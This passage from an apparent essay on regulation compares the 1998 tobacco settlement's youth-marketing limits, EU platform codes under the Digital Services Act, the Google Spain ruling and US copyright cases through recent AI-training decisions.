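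The companies first tried to settle every claim at once with a $368.5 billion deal, announced in June 1997, but it needed legislation from Congress, and the Senate abandoned the bill a year later. Four states settled on their own. On 23 November 1998 the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest manufacturers, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard. The companies promised about $206 billion over 25 years and further payments after that, rising with inflation and falling if they sold fewer cigarettes. In return the states gave up their claims for medical costs, though individual smokers could still sue. UChicago Medicine's *Cigarette ads target youth, violating $250 billion 1998 settlement* (2002) gives a higher total because it includes the four earlier deals.

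The companies also agreed to stop using cartoons, billboards, advertisements on public transport, branded clothing and paid placement in films, and to limit sponsorship and free samples. A general clause forbade them to target people under 18 "directly or indirectly". A court in each state entered the terms as a consent decree, which that state's attorney general can enforce.

| | Code of 1964 | Settlement of 1998 |
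|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Nine manufacturers | Four manufacturers and 46 states |
| Whom it protected | People under 21 | People under 18 |
| Who enforced it | An administrator the industry hired | Attorneys general, through state courts |
| How a company could leave | By resigning | It could not, without a court's consent |
| What became of it | Enforcement ended in 1970 | Still in force |

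The settlement could also go further than a statute or regulation might have. Massachusetts tried to ban outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds, but the Supreme Court struck the rule down in 2001, partly because it restricted too much speech to adults. By then the four companies had already taken down their billboards across the country, as they had agreed to do in the settlement.

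### Magazine advertising before and after

The agreement set no numerical limit for magazines, so researchers could test the effect of the general clause on targeting by itself. Charles King of Harvard Business School and Michael Siegel of Boston University compared the advertising of 15 cigarette brands in 38 national magazines from 1995 to 2000. They measured reach, the percentage of 12- to 17-year-olds who had at least one opportunity to see a brand's advertisements. King (2002) described the results to a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Charles King III*. In the two years after the settlement, advertisements for Marlboro, Newport and Camel, the brands most popular with teenagers, still reached an average of more than 80 per cent of this age group. Advertising spending on the 15 brands in these magazines rose by 33 per cent in 1999, to its highest level in the period.

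Philip Morris stopped advertising in youth-oriented magazines in September 2000. King and Siegel counted a magazine as youth-oriented if more than 15 per cent of its readers, or more than 2 million of them, were young. They estimated that Marlboro would still have reached 57 per cent of teenagers under a full year of this policy. Reach counts a teenager who might have seen one advertisement the same as one who might have seen twenty, so exposure could have fallen without showing up in these figures.

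Paul Chung, Craig Garfield and colleagues at the University of Chicago tried to establish the companies' intent. They tracked about 12,000 advertisements, which cost $1.01 billion, in the 36 most widely read magazines from 1997 to 2000. The number of advertisements in youth magazines fell by 26 per cent, but the companies moved towards magazines just below the same two Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thresholds. R.J. Reynolds and Brown & Williamson cut their targeting of young readers by about 30 per cent in magazines with more than 2 million young readers, and increased it by about 60 per cent in magazines below that limit. Philip Morris concentrated on magazines where the share of young readers approached the 15 per cent limit, such as *Glamour*.

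UChicago Medicine, the university's medical centre, announced this as a violation of the settlement. The researchers' argument is strong but not conclusive, because magazines that teenagers read also tend to attract people in their early twenties, whom the companies could lawfully target. The companies could also say that they had kept to the only official numbers available. The study does establish that the companies' advertising buyers responded much more readily to a precise limit than to a broad promise, even though the limit was not part of the settlement.

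### California against R.J. Reynolds

California's attorney general sued R.J. Reynolds over its magazine advertising, and in 2002 a judge in San Diego found that the company had broken the ban on targeting youth. The company had carefully studied how often its advertisements reached adult smokers but had done little to limit how often they reached teenagers, who saw them about as often. The judge imposed a $20 million penalty. In 2004 an appeal court upheld the finding but told the trial court to reconsider the amount. The company settled that December for $17.25 million.

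Lieberman (2004), in *The effect of enforcement of the Master Settlement Agreement on youth exposure*, credits enforcement of the bans on youth targeting and cartoons with a significant reduction in young people's exposure to print advertising. Lieberman worked in the tobacco section of the attorney general's office and was therefore assessing the work of close colleagues. However, the timing is consistent with the claim, because the studies that found little change ended in 2000, before the California ruling.

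In later surveys, Israel Agaku and colleagues also found that the share of American middle and high school students who reported seeing tobacco advertising in newspapers and magazines fell from 65 per cent in 2000 to 37 per cent in 2012, while the share who reported seeing it on the internet rose from 22 to 43 per cent. The big companies also kept making advertisements that appealed to teenagers. After R.J. Reynolds launched Camel No. 9, a brand for women, in 2007, John Pierce and colleagues found that the proportion of teenage girls who could name a favourite cigarette advertisement had risen by ten percentage points.

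### How much credit the settlement deserves

Fewer magazine advertisements need not mean less marketing. Magazines lost readers and advertisers of every kind in these years, and cigarette companies had other places to spend. *Reported awareness of tobacco advertising and promotion in China compared to Thailand* puts their total American marketing spending at $8.24 billion in 1999, up 22 per cent in a year, and $14.15 billion in 2004. Most of the 2004 sum paid for discounts on shop prices, which the settlement did not restrict. King pointed out that magazines accounted for less than 5 per cent of the 1999 total and that nobody outside the companies monitored most of the rest.

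The share of high school students who smoked fell from about 36 per cent in 1997 to 28 per cent in 2001 and 22 per cent in 2003. But many states raised cigarette taxes in those years, and some banned smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars. The Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) credits the long decline in smoking to taxes, legislation, advertising rules, health reports, nicotine medication and the settlement together, without estimating how much each contributed.

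The 1998 settlement probably did reduce teenage smoking, but its marketing bans may have been the smaller part of the reason. The manufacturers raised wholesale prices by about 45 cents a packet as soon as they signed, and teenagers are more sensitive to price than adults. The agreement also paid for a national anti-smoking campaign called *truth*, which Matthew Farrelly and colleagues estimated was responsible for about 22 per cent of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002.

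### Who paid, and who gained

The price rise is also grounds for a serious objection to the settlement. Economists Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer argued in 1998 that the payments in the failed national deal were really a tax on cigarettes that would fall mostly on smokers, not shareholders. The same reasoning applies to the final agreement, since payments depend on current sales. Smokers are poorer than average, and those who did not quit paid for the industry's deception of them. Defenders can answer that a higher price was also one of the best ways to help smokers quit, but few legislators had voted for it in that form.

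A second complaint is that the deal protected the companies that signed it. The settlement had raised their costs, so small manufacturers outside it could have undersold them. The agreement encouraged states to pass laws that make outsiders pay into escrow accounts for each cigarette they sell. A state that does not enforce its law can lose part of its payment. Small manufacturers challenged these laws on antitrust grounds, without lasting success. The states had a reasonable case, because a company should not escape the cost of treating its customers' illnesses by declining to sign. But the arrangement also gave states, particularly those that had borrowed against future payments, a financial interest in the big companies' sales. Most states spent little of the money on preventing smoking.

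The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the FDA had no authority over tobacco, and Congress gave it that authority in 2009. Federal rules that took effect in 2010 banned free cigarettes, branded clothing and tobacco sponsorship of sports and concerts. They apply to every manufacturer, including those that never signed the settlement.

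## European codes for online platforms

Two voluntary European codes for online platforms have become part of a statute, whereas a court settlement replaced the American cigarette code after it failed. The European Commission, the EU's executive, agreed the first code with technology companies in 2016 to deal with illegal hate speech, and encouraged a second on disinformation in 2018. In 2025 it recognised both under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law that lets it fine the largest platforms. Search engines had to follow a rule from a court case that Google fought, in which the EU's highest court ruled in 2014 that people can have certain results removed from searches for their names.

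### The hate speech code

On 31 May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube promised the European Commission that they would review most valid reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and remove the material if necessary. Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, LinkedIn and others joined later (European Commission, *The EU Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*). Illegal hate speech meant public incitement to violence or hatred against people because of their race, religion or national or ethnic origin, which EU governments had agreed in 2008 to make a crime. The definition does not formally cover hatred based on gender, sexuality or disability (Griffin, 2024, *Codes of Conduct in the Digital Services Act*).

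The code had no sanctions, so the Commission relied on testing the companies and publishing the results. In each round, outside organisations spent about six weeks reporting posts they considered illegal. They recorded how quickly each company reviewed a report and whether it removed the post. In the 2022 round, 36 organisations from 21 member states took part, according to *Seventh evaluation of the Code of Conduct*.

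| Round | Results published | Reviewed within 24 hours (%) | Removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2016 | 40 | 28 |
| 2 | June 2017 | 51 | 59 |
| 3 | January 2018 | 82 | 70 |
| 4 | February 2019 | 89 | 72 |
| 5 | June 2020 | 90.4 | 71 |
| 6 | October 2021 | 81 | 62.5 |
| 7 | November 2022 | 64.4 | 63.6 |

The first row comes from Agence Europe, the last three from the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022), and the others from the Commission's announcements at the time.

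In 2020 Věra Jourová, the Commission vice-president responsible for the code, called it a success story (EU Reporter, *Commission publishes EU Code of Conduct on countering illegal #HateSpeech online*, 2020). The companies had become faster, but the code was not the only reason. In June 2017 the German parliament passed a law requiring large platforms to delete obviously illegal posts within 24 hours, with fines of up to €50 million. The largest rise in the review rate, from 51 to 82 per cent, came between the second and third rounds, just as that law was taking effect.

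The removal rate is harder to interpret because nobody knows what it should have been. The organisations believed the posts they reported were illegal, but no court had ruled on them, so a company that removed every one might have removed some lawful posts.

From 2020 to 2022 the review rate fell by 26 percentage points. TikTok was the only company to improve in the last round, from 82.5 to 91.7 per cent. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter does not explain the fall, since the organisations ran their tests in the spring of 2022 and Musk took over in October. The companies may have been turning their attention to the DSA, which was almost complete, but this is a guess. Even after the fall, the average was above the simple majority that the companies had promised, a target so low that performance could get much worse without anyone breaking the code.

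The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which represents national regulators, recognised a revised code on 20 January 2025. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) covers tests from November and December 2025. Only five of the 12 signatory services received reports, and they kept their promise to review at least half within 24 hours. All five except X (formerly Twitter) disputed a significant share of the cases or classed them as errors, often because an organisation had used the wrong reporting channel. The Commission warned against comparing the results with earlier rounds because the method had changed so much. The results therefore cannot show whether legal recognition reversed the decline.

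### The disinformation code

Disinformation is a harder subject for a code, because most false statements are legal. The 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation defined it as verifiably false or misleading information that is created or spread for profit or to deceive the public, and that may cause public harm. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed it. Among other things, they promised to cut off advertising income from sites that spread disinformation, label political advertisements and close fake accounts.

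Each signatory chose which commitments to accept and reported on its own progress. Before the companies signed, a panel of media, academic and consumer representatives had objected that the code had no measurable objectives and did not amount to self-regulation. In 2020 the Commission found that the companies applied the code unevenly and provided too little data for anyone to judge the results. Griffin records that European media regulators also recommended moving towards co-regulation.

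The Commission published guidance in 2021, and in June 2022 a larger group signed a revised code with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. The major platforms now had to report every six months, and other signatories once a year. According to its preamble, the revised code was meant to become a code under the DSA.

Twitter withdrew from the code in May 2023, seven months after Musk bought the company. Jourová acknowledged that the code was voluntary, but warned that Twitter's "actions and compliance with EU law will be scrutinised vigorously and urgently." Her warning resembles Richard Wiley's pressure on the American networks over family viewing, except that European legislators had put the link between the code and the law in writing.

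In October 2024 the remaining signatories asked for recognition under the DSA, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*. The Commission and the Board agreed on 13 February 2025. Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part* reported that all the major platforms except X had agreed to make their commitments official. The code took effect under the DSA on 1 July. Irish Legal News' *Disinformation code of practice to be integrated into EU Digital Services Act* reported 42 signatories.

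Some signatories, however, had dropped commitments before the code gained legal weight. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube. Democracy Reporting International, a research group in Berlin, found that the large platforms had made about 31 per cent fewer commitments than in 2022. Companies could still choose their commitments, and they had more reason to avoid them once auditors would check compliance.

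### What the DSA adds to a code

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission decides which services qualify. In August 2026 it added Roblox and Reddit as platforms and ChatGPT as a search engine, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. Under the text of the law, published by the Council of the EU, codes matter at several points in the process:

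1. At least once a year, the company assesses the "systemic risks" of its service, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, public health or children.
2. The company must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks. The law's list of possible measures includes cooperating with other platforms through a code.
3. An independent auditor, whom the company pays, checks each year whether it has met its duties under the DSA and any commitments it made under a recognised code. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to adopt a report on what it will change, or to justify not following the advice.
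4. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The company must then submit a plan to correct the breach, which can include joining a code.

Under the law's preamble, the Commission may accept that following a code is an appropriate way to reduce a risk. If a company refuses an invitation to take part "without proper explanations", the Commission may take this into account when deciding whether it broke the law. But joining a code and carrying it out does not by itself create a presumption of compliance. A DSA code is therefore more like custom in a negligence case than like the safe harbour in American children's privacy law.

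Unlike Australia's registered codes, a DSA code binds only the companies that sign it, and leaving is not in itself a breach. A company that leaves loses a convenient way to show that it is dealing with a risk, and has to persuade the Commission that its own measures are good enough. The duties are so broad that the Commission has a lot of discretion in judging those measures. Griffin concludes that the largest platforms are in effect obliged to take part. The think tank interface is more cautious. It notes that a company that refuses is not necessarily breaking the law, but must explain how it will comply and could face an investigation.

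X is the main test of this disagreement. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, seven months after it left the disinformation code. The proceedings covered its measures against information manipulation, among other matters, but the fine that followed two years later was for breaching other duties. Leaving the code may have brought X more scrutiny, as Jourová had warned, though Musk's other changes to the service would probably have done so anyway.

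### Fines and settlements up to December 2026

The Commission had imposed three fines under the DSA by July 2026, listed in Jahangir (2026), *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*.

| Company | Date | Fine | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2025 | €120 million | Misleading "verified" badges, and failures on advertising transparency and data for researchers |
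| Temu | May 2026 | €200 million | Poor assessment of the risk from illegal products |
| AliExpress | July 2026 | €550 million | Poor assessment and reduction of the same risk |

None of these fines was based on a code. X broke duties in the DSA itself, according to Bellissens (2026) in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. Temu and AliExpress are online shops and had not signed either of the codes on speech. AliExpress had signed the Product Safety Pledge, a voluntary 2018 code in which marketplaces promised to act within days on reports of dangerous goods. The DSA's preamble names the pledge as one of the efforts on which its codes could build. But the Commission fined AliExpress for breaching its legal duties to assess and reduce risks, according to *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (European Commission,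 2026).

The DSA also allows a company to avoid a fine by agreeing binding commitments with the Commission. AliExpress did this in June 2025 to settle several other parts of its case. When the Commission fined AliExpress the next year, it found that these commitments lacked specific, measurable targets and outside verification, Jahangir reported. Critics had found much the same faults in the 2018 disinformation code, so making the commitments legally binding had not made them more precise.

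The companies have since had to show how they will correct the breaches. The Commission accepted X's proposals on 15 July 2026, according to Satellifacts' *Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026), although the Board had thought some of them insufficient. It accepted Temu's plan in October, as Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reported. AliExpress had until 20 October to submit its plan and said it would appeal against the fine.

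The most recent cases again concern social media. In November 2026 the Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok was in breach of the DSA, a formal accusation to which the company can reply. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported that the Commission wanted TikTok to change its recommendations. On 3 December, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements, a risk that had remained largely unchanged through four of Meta's annual assessments. That case, too, is about the DSA's own duties. The same day, Meta settled a different part of its case by agreeing to simplify its reporting tools and give users more ways to challenge moderation decisions, according to Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report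 illegal content under EU rules* (2026).

Recognised codes are still quite new, and the Commission may yet use one in a decision. So far, it appears to rely more on rules it wrote itself. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) notes that the Commission seems increasingly willing to use its guidelines on protecting minors as a benchmark. The Commission writes those guidelines after public consultation and does not need companies to sign them.

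### The Google Spain ruling

The rule on search results began with two notices in *La Vanguardia*, a Barcelona newspaper. The notices, published in 1998, advertised an auction of property to recover social security debts owed by Mario Costeja González. Twelve years later, a Google search for his name still led to them, although he had settled the matter years earlier. He complained to the Spanish data protection agency. It rejected his complaint against the newspaper, which had published the notices lawfully on a ministry's orders, but told Google to remove the links. Google challenged this in a Spanish court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the EU's 1995 data protection directive.

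The Court ruled on 13 May 2014 in *Google Spain v AEPD and Mario Costeja González*. Its reasoning had four main steps:

1. A search engine that finds, indexes and displays pages containing personal data is processing that data, and the company running it is responsible for this processing under the directive.
2. European law applied even though an American company ran the search engine, because its Spanish subsidiary sold the advertising that made it profitable.
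3. Searching for a name can produce a detailed profile of a person that no single page contains. Google may therefore have to remove a link even if the page itself is lawful and stays online.
4. People can demand removal if the information is inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant or excessive. Their rights generally outweigh both Google's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page by searching for their name. The balance can change if, for example, the person has a role in public life.

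Few people expected such a broad ruling. In 2013 the Court's adviser in the case, Niilo Jääskinen, had argued that a search engine was not generally responsible for personal data on other people's pages, and that the directive contained no general right to be forgotten.

### How Google carried it out

The judges set out a principle but no procedure for Google to follow in applying it. At the end of May 2014 Google opened an online request form, which drew about 12,000 requests on the first day. Applicants list the pages they object to and give their reasons, and Google's staff decide. Applicants who are turned down can complain to a national data protection authority or go to court. Google removes a result only from searches for the person's name, so other searches can still find the page.

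*Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (2019), by Theo Bertram, Elie Bursztein and colleagues, mostly at Google, reports that people asked Google to remove 3.2 million web addresses in five years, and that it removed about 45 per cent of those it reviewed. A group of 1,000 requesters, including law firms and reputation managers, made 16 per cent of the requests. The team's earlier paper on the first three years found that a third of the addresses led to social media and directories, and a fifth to news and government sites, which mostly described the applicant's legal history. By 2024 Google had received well over a million requests covering more than five million addresses.

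The Commission had already used the phrase "right to be forgotten" before the ruling, in its 2012 proposal for a new data protection law. That law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), replaced the directive that the Court had interpreted and has applied since May 2018. Its Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased by any organisation that holds it, not only search engines, with an explicit exception for freedom of expression and information. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In 2020 the Swedish authority fined Google 75 million kronor, about €7 million, partly for not removing results properly, although a court later reduced the amount.

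Later cases settled how far the right extends. The French data protection authority fined Google €100,000 in 2016 for not removing results from its sites worldwide. In 2019 the Court of Justice ruled that EU law required removal only across the EU, an outcome similar to that of the Australian case over the Sydney stabbing video. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that Google must remove a result if the applicant proves that the information is manifestly inaccurate, and that the applicant does not first have to win a case against the publisher.

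The rule has lasted more than 12 years and outlived the directive on which the Court based it. It bound Google immediately and other search engines through precedent, and none of them could withdraw from it the way Twitter withdrew from the disinformation code.

### Pressure on lawful speech

The objection that Australia's rules push services to remove lawful posts applies in Europe too. Under the 2016 code, companies checked reported posts against their own terms of service first and national law only where necessary. They could therefore remove lawful posts, and the Commission's tests did not measure how often they did. The digital rights groups European Digital Rights (EDRi) and Access Now withdrew from talks with the Commission in 2016 because they objected to leaving decisions about the law to private companies.

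*Google Spain* raises the same problem, because a publisher has no right to a hearing before Google removes a link to its work. In July 2014 Google removed links to several *Guardian* articles, including some about a football referee who had misled people about a penalty decision, and restored some of them after the newspaper protested. A committee of the House of Lords called the ruling unworkable and wrong in principle. Google refused more than half of the requests, which suggests that it did not remove whatever people asked, but does not show that it chose correctly.

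The Commission replies that the DSA protects users as well as restricting them. Platforms must give reasons when they remove a post, and users can appeal inside the company or to an outside dispute body. Meta's commitments of December 2026 dealt partly with these appeals. These protections are a considerable improvement on the 2016 code, but they help only people who know about the removal and appeal. They also don't resolve Griffin's more general objection. She questions whether companies and officials should settle contested political issues in informal negotiations that the largest platforms are likely to dominate. She is still cautiously optimistic about the codes, because they can make vague duties more precise and let outside groups help write them.

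### Self-reports that outsiders cannot check

Most public information about compliance comes from the companies themselves. Under the disinformation code, platforms report on their own measures, and outsiders can rarely tell how much disinformation they missed. Google's figures on removals have the same weakness. In 2015, 80 academics asked Google to publish more about how it decided on removal requests, because its totals did not show which kinds succeeded.

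Campaigners want the Commission to test the companies' accounts against outside evidence. Sarah K, writing for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, argues that platforms "cannot mark their own homework" and sees progress in the recent cases. The Commission called Meta's assessment of the risk to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not properly considered outside evidence of how many of them used its services. According to Jahangir, the Board's second annual report also found that outsiders consistently identified risks the platforms' own assessments had missed.

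The DSA uses audits and access to data to check platforms' compliance. An auditor cannot accept fees that depend on the result, or serve the same company for more than ten years in a row. But the company still pays its auditor, as in the safe-harbour programmes for children's privacy, so auditors have some reason not to be strict. Data access for independent researchers may be a better check. X was fined partly for failing to provide it. Without stronger monitoring, interface warns, the codes could remain "performative rather than impactful".

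### Opposition from Washington

In the United States, Section 230 protects online services from most liability for their users' posts, and the First Amendment protects most hate speech. President Trump's administration has treated the European rules as censorship and a trade barrier. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign regulation of American technology companies. That July, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published a report calling the DSA a foreign censorship threat. In December, after the fine on X, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate and Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the DSA.

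The Commission replied that the DSA applies to every company that offers its services in the EU, and that the X decision concerned transparency, not opinions. Peers notes that nearly half of the companies with designated services are not American, and that Chinese companies owe €750 million of the €870 million in fines. The French Foreign Ministry called compliance obligatory in *European commission fine against X* (2025). EDRi, which had rejected the hate speech code in 2016, welcomed enforcement of the law in *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025) and praised the Commission for acting despite political pressure.

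The figures are evidence against the charge that Europe singles out American companies, but they don't show that its voluntary codes are really voluntary. Griffin, who wants stronger rules for platforms, calls the DSA's description of them as voluntary "arguably disingenuous". European codes may also affect Americans, because a platform that changes its worldwide terms of service to satisfy a code may remove posts in the United States too.

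## Copyright rules made in court, from file sharing to AI training

In American copyright law, courts usually acted first, whereas European platforms signed codes before they took on legal duties. Owners of films, music or books sued whoever had built a new way of copying them, judges decided how much of the copying was lawful, and companies then changed their products. Companies respond to these suits because they risk large damages. Section 230 does not protect them from copyright claims, and a court can award $750 to $30,000 for each work copied, or up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful, without proof of loss.

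### Betamax, Napster and Grokster

In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over Betamax, a home video recorder. Sony had copied nothing itself, so the studios argued that it was responsible for its customers' copying. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four in *Sony Corp. of America v. Universal City Studios* (1984). It adapted a rule from patent law and held that the seller of a copying machine is not liable for what buyers do with it if the machine is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Betamax met this test because most users recorded programmes to watch later, and some copyright owners, including the children's presenter Fred Rogers, did not object.

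The Court also held that recording a programme to watch later was lawful even if the owner did object, because it was fair use. Fair use is a defence that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use. A commercial purpose counts against the copier. Since 1994 a "transformative" purpose, which adds something new, has counted strongly in the copier's favour.
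2. The nature of the work. Factual works get less protection than fiction.
3. How much of the work the user copied.
4. The effect on the market for the work.

The studios had not shown that home recording was likely to harm them. Within a few years they were earning more from video cassettes than from cinemas, so the majority seems to have judged the video recorder's effect on the film business better than the studios did.

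Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy music files from one another's computers using an index on its own servers. In *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001) the Ninth Circuit held that the users were infringing, since they got for nothing what they would ordinarily have to buy. It accepted that under *Sony* Napster was not liable merely because its software could be used to infringe. But it held that a company contributes to infringement if it knows of specific infringing material on its system and leaves it there. The record companies had told Napster about more than 12,000 infringing files, which it could have blocked. Napster could not filter well enough to satisfy the trial judge, and shut down in July 2001.

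Programmers responded with file-sharing software that had no central index, so its distributors could not know what any user copied. Two of them, Grokster and StreamCast, won in the lower courts for that reason. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005). It left the *Sony* rule in place but added that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement is liable for the resulting infringement, whatever the product's lawful uses. Much of the evidence came from the companies' own files. Both had courted former Napster users, neither had tried to build a filter, and both sold advertising, so they earned more when people copied more. Grokster closed that November and agreed to pay $50 million.

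The *Sony* rule has lasted more than forty years, while the *Napster* rule, under which knowledge of infringement was enough for contributory liability, lasted about twenty-five. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music* (2026), the Supreme Court limited contributory liability to companies that induce infringement or offer a service tailored to it.

### Notice and takedown

Congress wrote the rule for websites before most of the websites that depend on it existed. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) gives services that store users' material a safe harbour from damages if they follow a procedure:

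1. The copyright owner sends a notice that identifies the work and where the copy is.
2. The service promptly removes the copy and tells the user who posted it.
3. The user can reply, under penalty of perjury, that the removal was a mistake.
4. The service then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner sues the user.

The service must also ban repeat infringers, and it loses its protection if it knows about particular infringing material and leaves it up. It has no duty to search for infringing material.

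### Viacom, the 2007 principles and Content ID

YouTube opened in 2005 and soon filled with television clips. On 2 February 2007 Viacom, which owned MTV and Comedy Central, sent YouTube a notice listing about 100,000 of them. YouTube had removed nearly all of them by the next business day, according to TV Technology's *YouTube wins copyright infringement lawsuit over Viacom*. Viacom still sued in March, for $1 billion. It argued that YouTube had known its site was full of infringing clips and profited from them, and so had lost the safe harbour.

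Discovery in Viacom's lawsuit against YouTube embarrassed both companies. eSchool News' *Major copyright ruling a victory for ‘user-generated content’* (2010) quotes a 2005 email in which one YouTube founder asked another to "please stop putting stolen videos on the site". According to Complete Music Update's *Viacom’s YouTube action relates only to pre-2008 infringement* (2010), YouTube's lawyers alleged that Viacom and its marketing agencies had uploaded clips as free promotion. This mattered legally because YouTube could hardly know which clips were infringing if Viacom had posted some of them.

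Judge Louis Stanton ruled for YouTube against Viacom in June 2010. He held that general awareness of infringement was not enough to lose the safe harbour, and that making YouTube police every upload would contradict the DMCA. The Second Circuit revived the case in 2012 because a jury might find that YouTube had known about specific clips, but it upheld the main principle. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported YouTube, says in its chronology of the case that the appeal court largely gutted Viacom's theories. Stanton ruled for YouTube again in 2013, and the companies settled in 2014, reportedly without payment.

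During the first year of the case, a group of media and internet companies wrote a code. UGC Principles' *Internet and Media Industry Leaders Unveil Principles to Foster Online Innovation* (2007) announced it on 18 October and listed supporters including Disney, Fox, CBS, Microsoft, MySpace and Viacom. Under the text on the UGC Principles site, video services were to install "highly effective" matching technology by the end of 2007 and block uploads that matched files supplied by copyright owners. In return, owners "should not assert" infringement claims against a service that followed all the principles in good faith, even if some infringing clips remained. The text disclaimed any legally binding duties, and nobody was assigned to check compliance. BetaNews' *Viacom and YouTube* (2010) described the hope that the code would become "a sort of 'television code' of online copyright".

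YouTube did not sign and instead built Content ID, which compares each upload with a database of reference files and lets the copyright owner block a match, track its audience or take a share of its advertising revenue. BetaNews dates the system's launch to June 2007 and Complete Music Update to May 2008, probably because YouTube introduced it in stages.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2006 | Warner Music licenses its videos to YouTube, which promises a system to identify them |
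| October 2006 | YouTube signs deals with Universal Music, Sony BMG and CBS, and Google agrees to buy it |
| March 2007 | Viacom sues |
| June 2007 | YouTube announces tests of video matching |
| 15 October 2007 | YouTube opens the system to copyright owners |
| 18 October 2007 | Other companies publish the principles |
| May 2008 | The period covered by Viacom's claims ends |
| June 2010 | Stanton rules for YouTube |

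In YouTube's case at least, both the principles and the judgment came too late to be the cause. Viacom's suit cannot have started the project either, because YouTube had promised Warner an identification system six months earlier. The suit probably sped up the work and made YouTube more willing to offer matching to companies that had not licensed their material to it.

Commercial interest, under a general threat of lawsuits, explains most of the rest. In September 2006 the head of Universal Music called video sites "copyright infringers" that owed his company money (Aquino, 2006, *The Video Sites They Are A-Changing*). Universal signed a licence with YouTube weeks later, and such a licence is worth little unless someone can count the plays. Content ID made the clips profitable for both sides. YouTube says it had paid owners $12 billion through the system by the end of 2024. No court ever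 ordered matching, and YouTube kept the system after winning in court.

The principles may have helped spread filtering among smaller sites, although MySpace had begun filtering before it signed. The principles gave signatories little protection against companies outside the group. Universal Music, which is not listed as a supporter, sued the video site Veoh in September 2007. Veoh signed the principles, used a filter and won in court, but the legal costs helped bankrupt it in 2010.

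Content ID is stricter than the DMCA in that it acts before anyone has sent a notice and cannot judge fair use. In the first half of 2021 it produced about 722 million claims. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1 per cent and won about 60 per cent of those disputes. The low dispute rate could mean that the system is accurate, or that users fear losing their accounts. A 2019 EU directive makes something like Content ID close to compulsory, because large platforms are liable for unlicensed uploads unless they have made "best efforts" to keep out works that owners have identified.

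### Three American rulings on AI training

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, most of it copied without permission. By February 2026 there were 80 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States, according to the UBC Wiki. The main question in these suits is whether this copying is fair use.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025) Judge William Alsup gave separate answers for the different things Anthropic had done with books:

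1. Training its Claude models was fair use. The purpose was to learn from the books in order to produce new text, which he thought highly transformative, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their work.
2. Buying printed books, scanning them and destroying the paper was also fair use, since each scan replaced a copy that Anthropic owned.
3. Downloading more than seven million pirated books and keeping them in a permanent library was not.

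Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but warned that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal. His reason was market dilution, meaning that a model trained on novels can produce so many competing novels that the originals sell less, even if no output copies any of them. He thought this could defeat fair use, but the 13 authors had offered almost no evidence of it.

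Alsup had dismissed the same argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. Copyright, he reasoned, does not protect authors from competition. Chhabria answered that schoolchildren cannot turn out countless books in a fraction of the usual time. The statute's fourth factor is the effect of the use on the market, which favours Chhabria, since the number of competing books is part of that effect. But *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), by a law professor who supports fair use, calls the harm speculative and collective, and a poor fit for rights that belong to individuals. Any one author would have trouble showing that the model's use of *their* book caused the flood of competing books.

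The first appeal court to rule on AI training decided an easier case. Ross Intelligence built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. Contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, many with questions based on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. In September 2026 the Third Circuit held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that copying 2,243 of them was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the court, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

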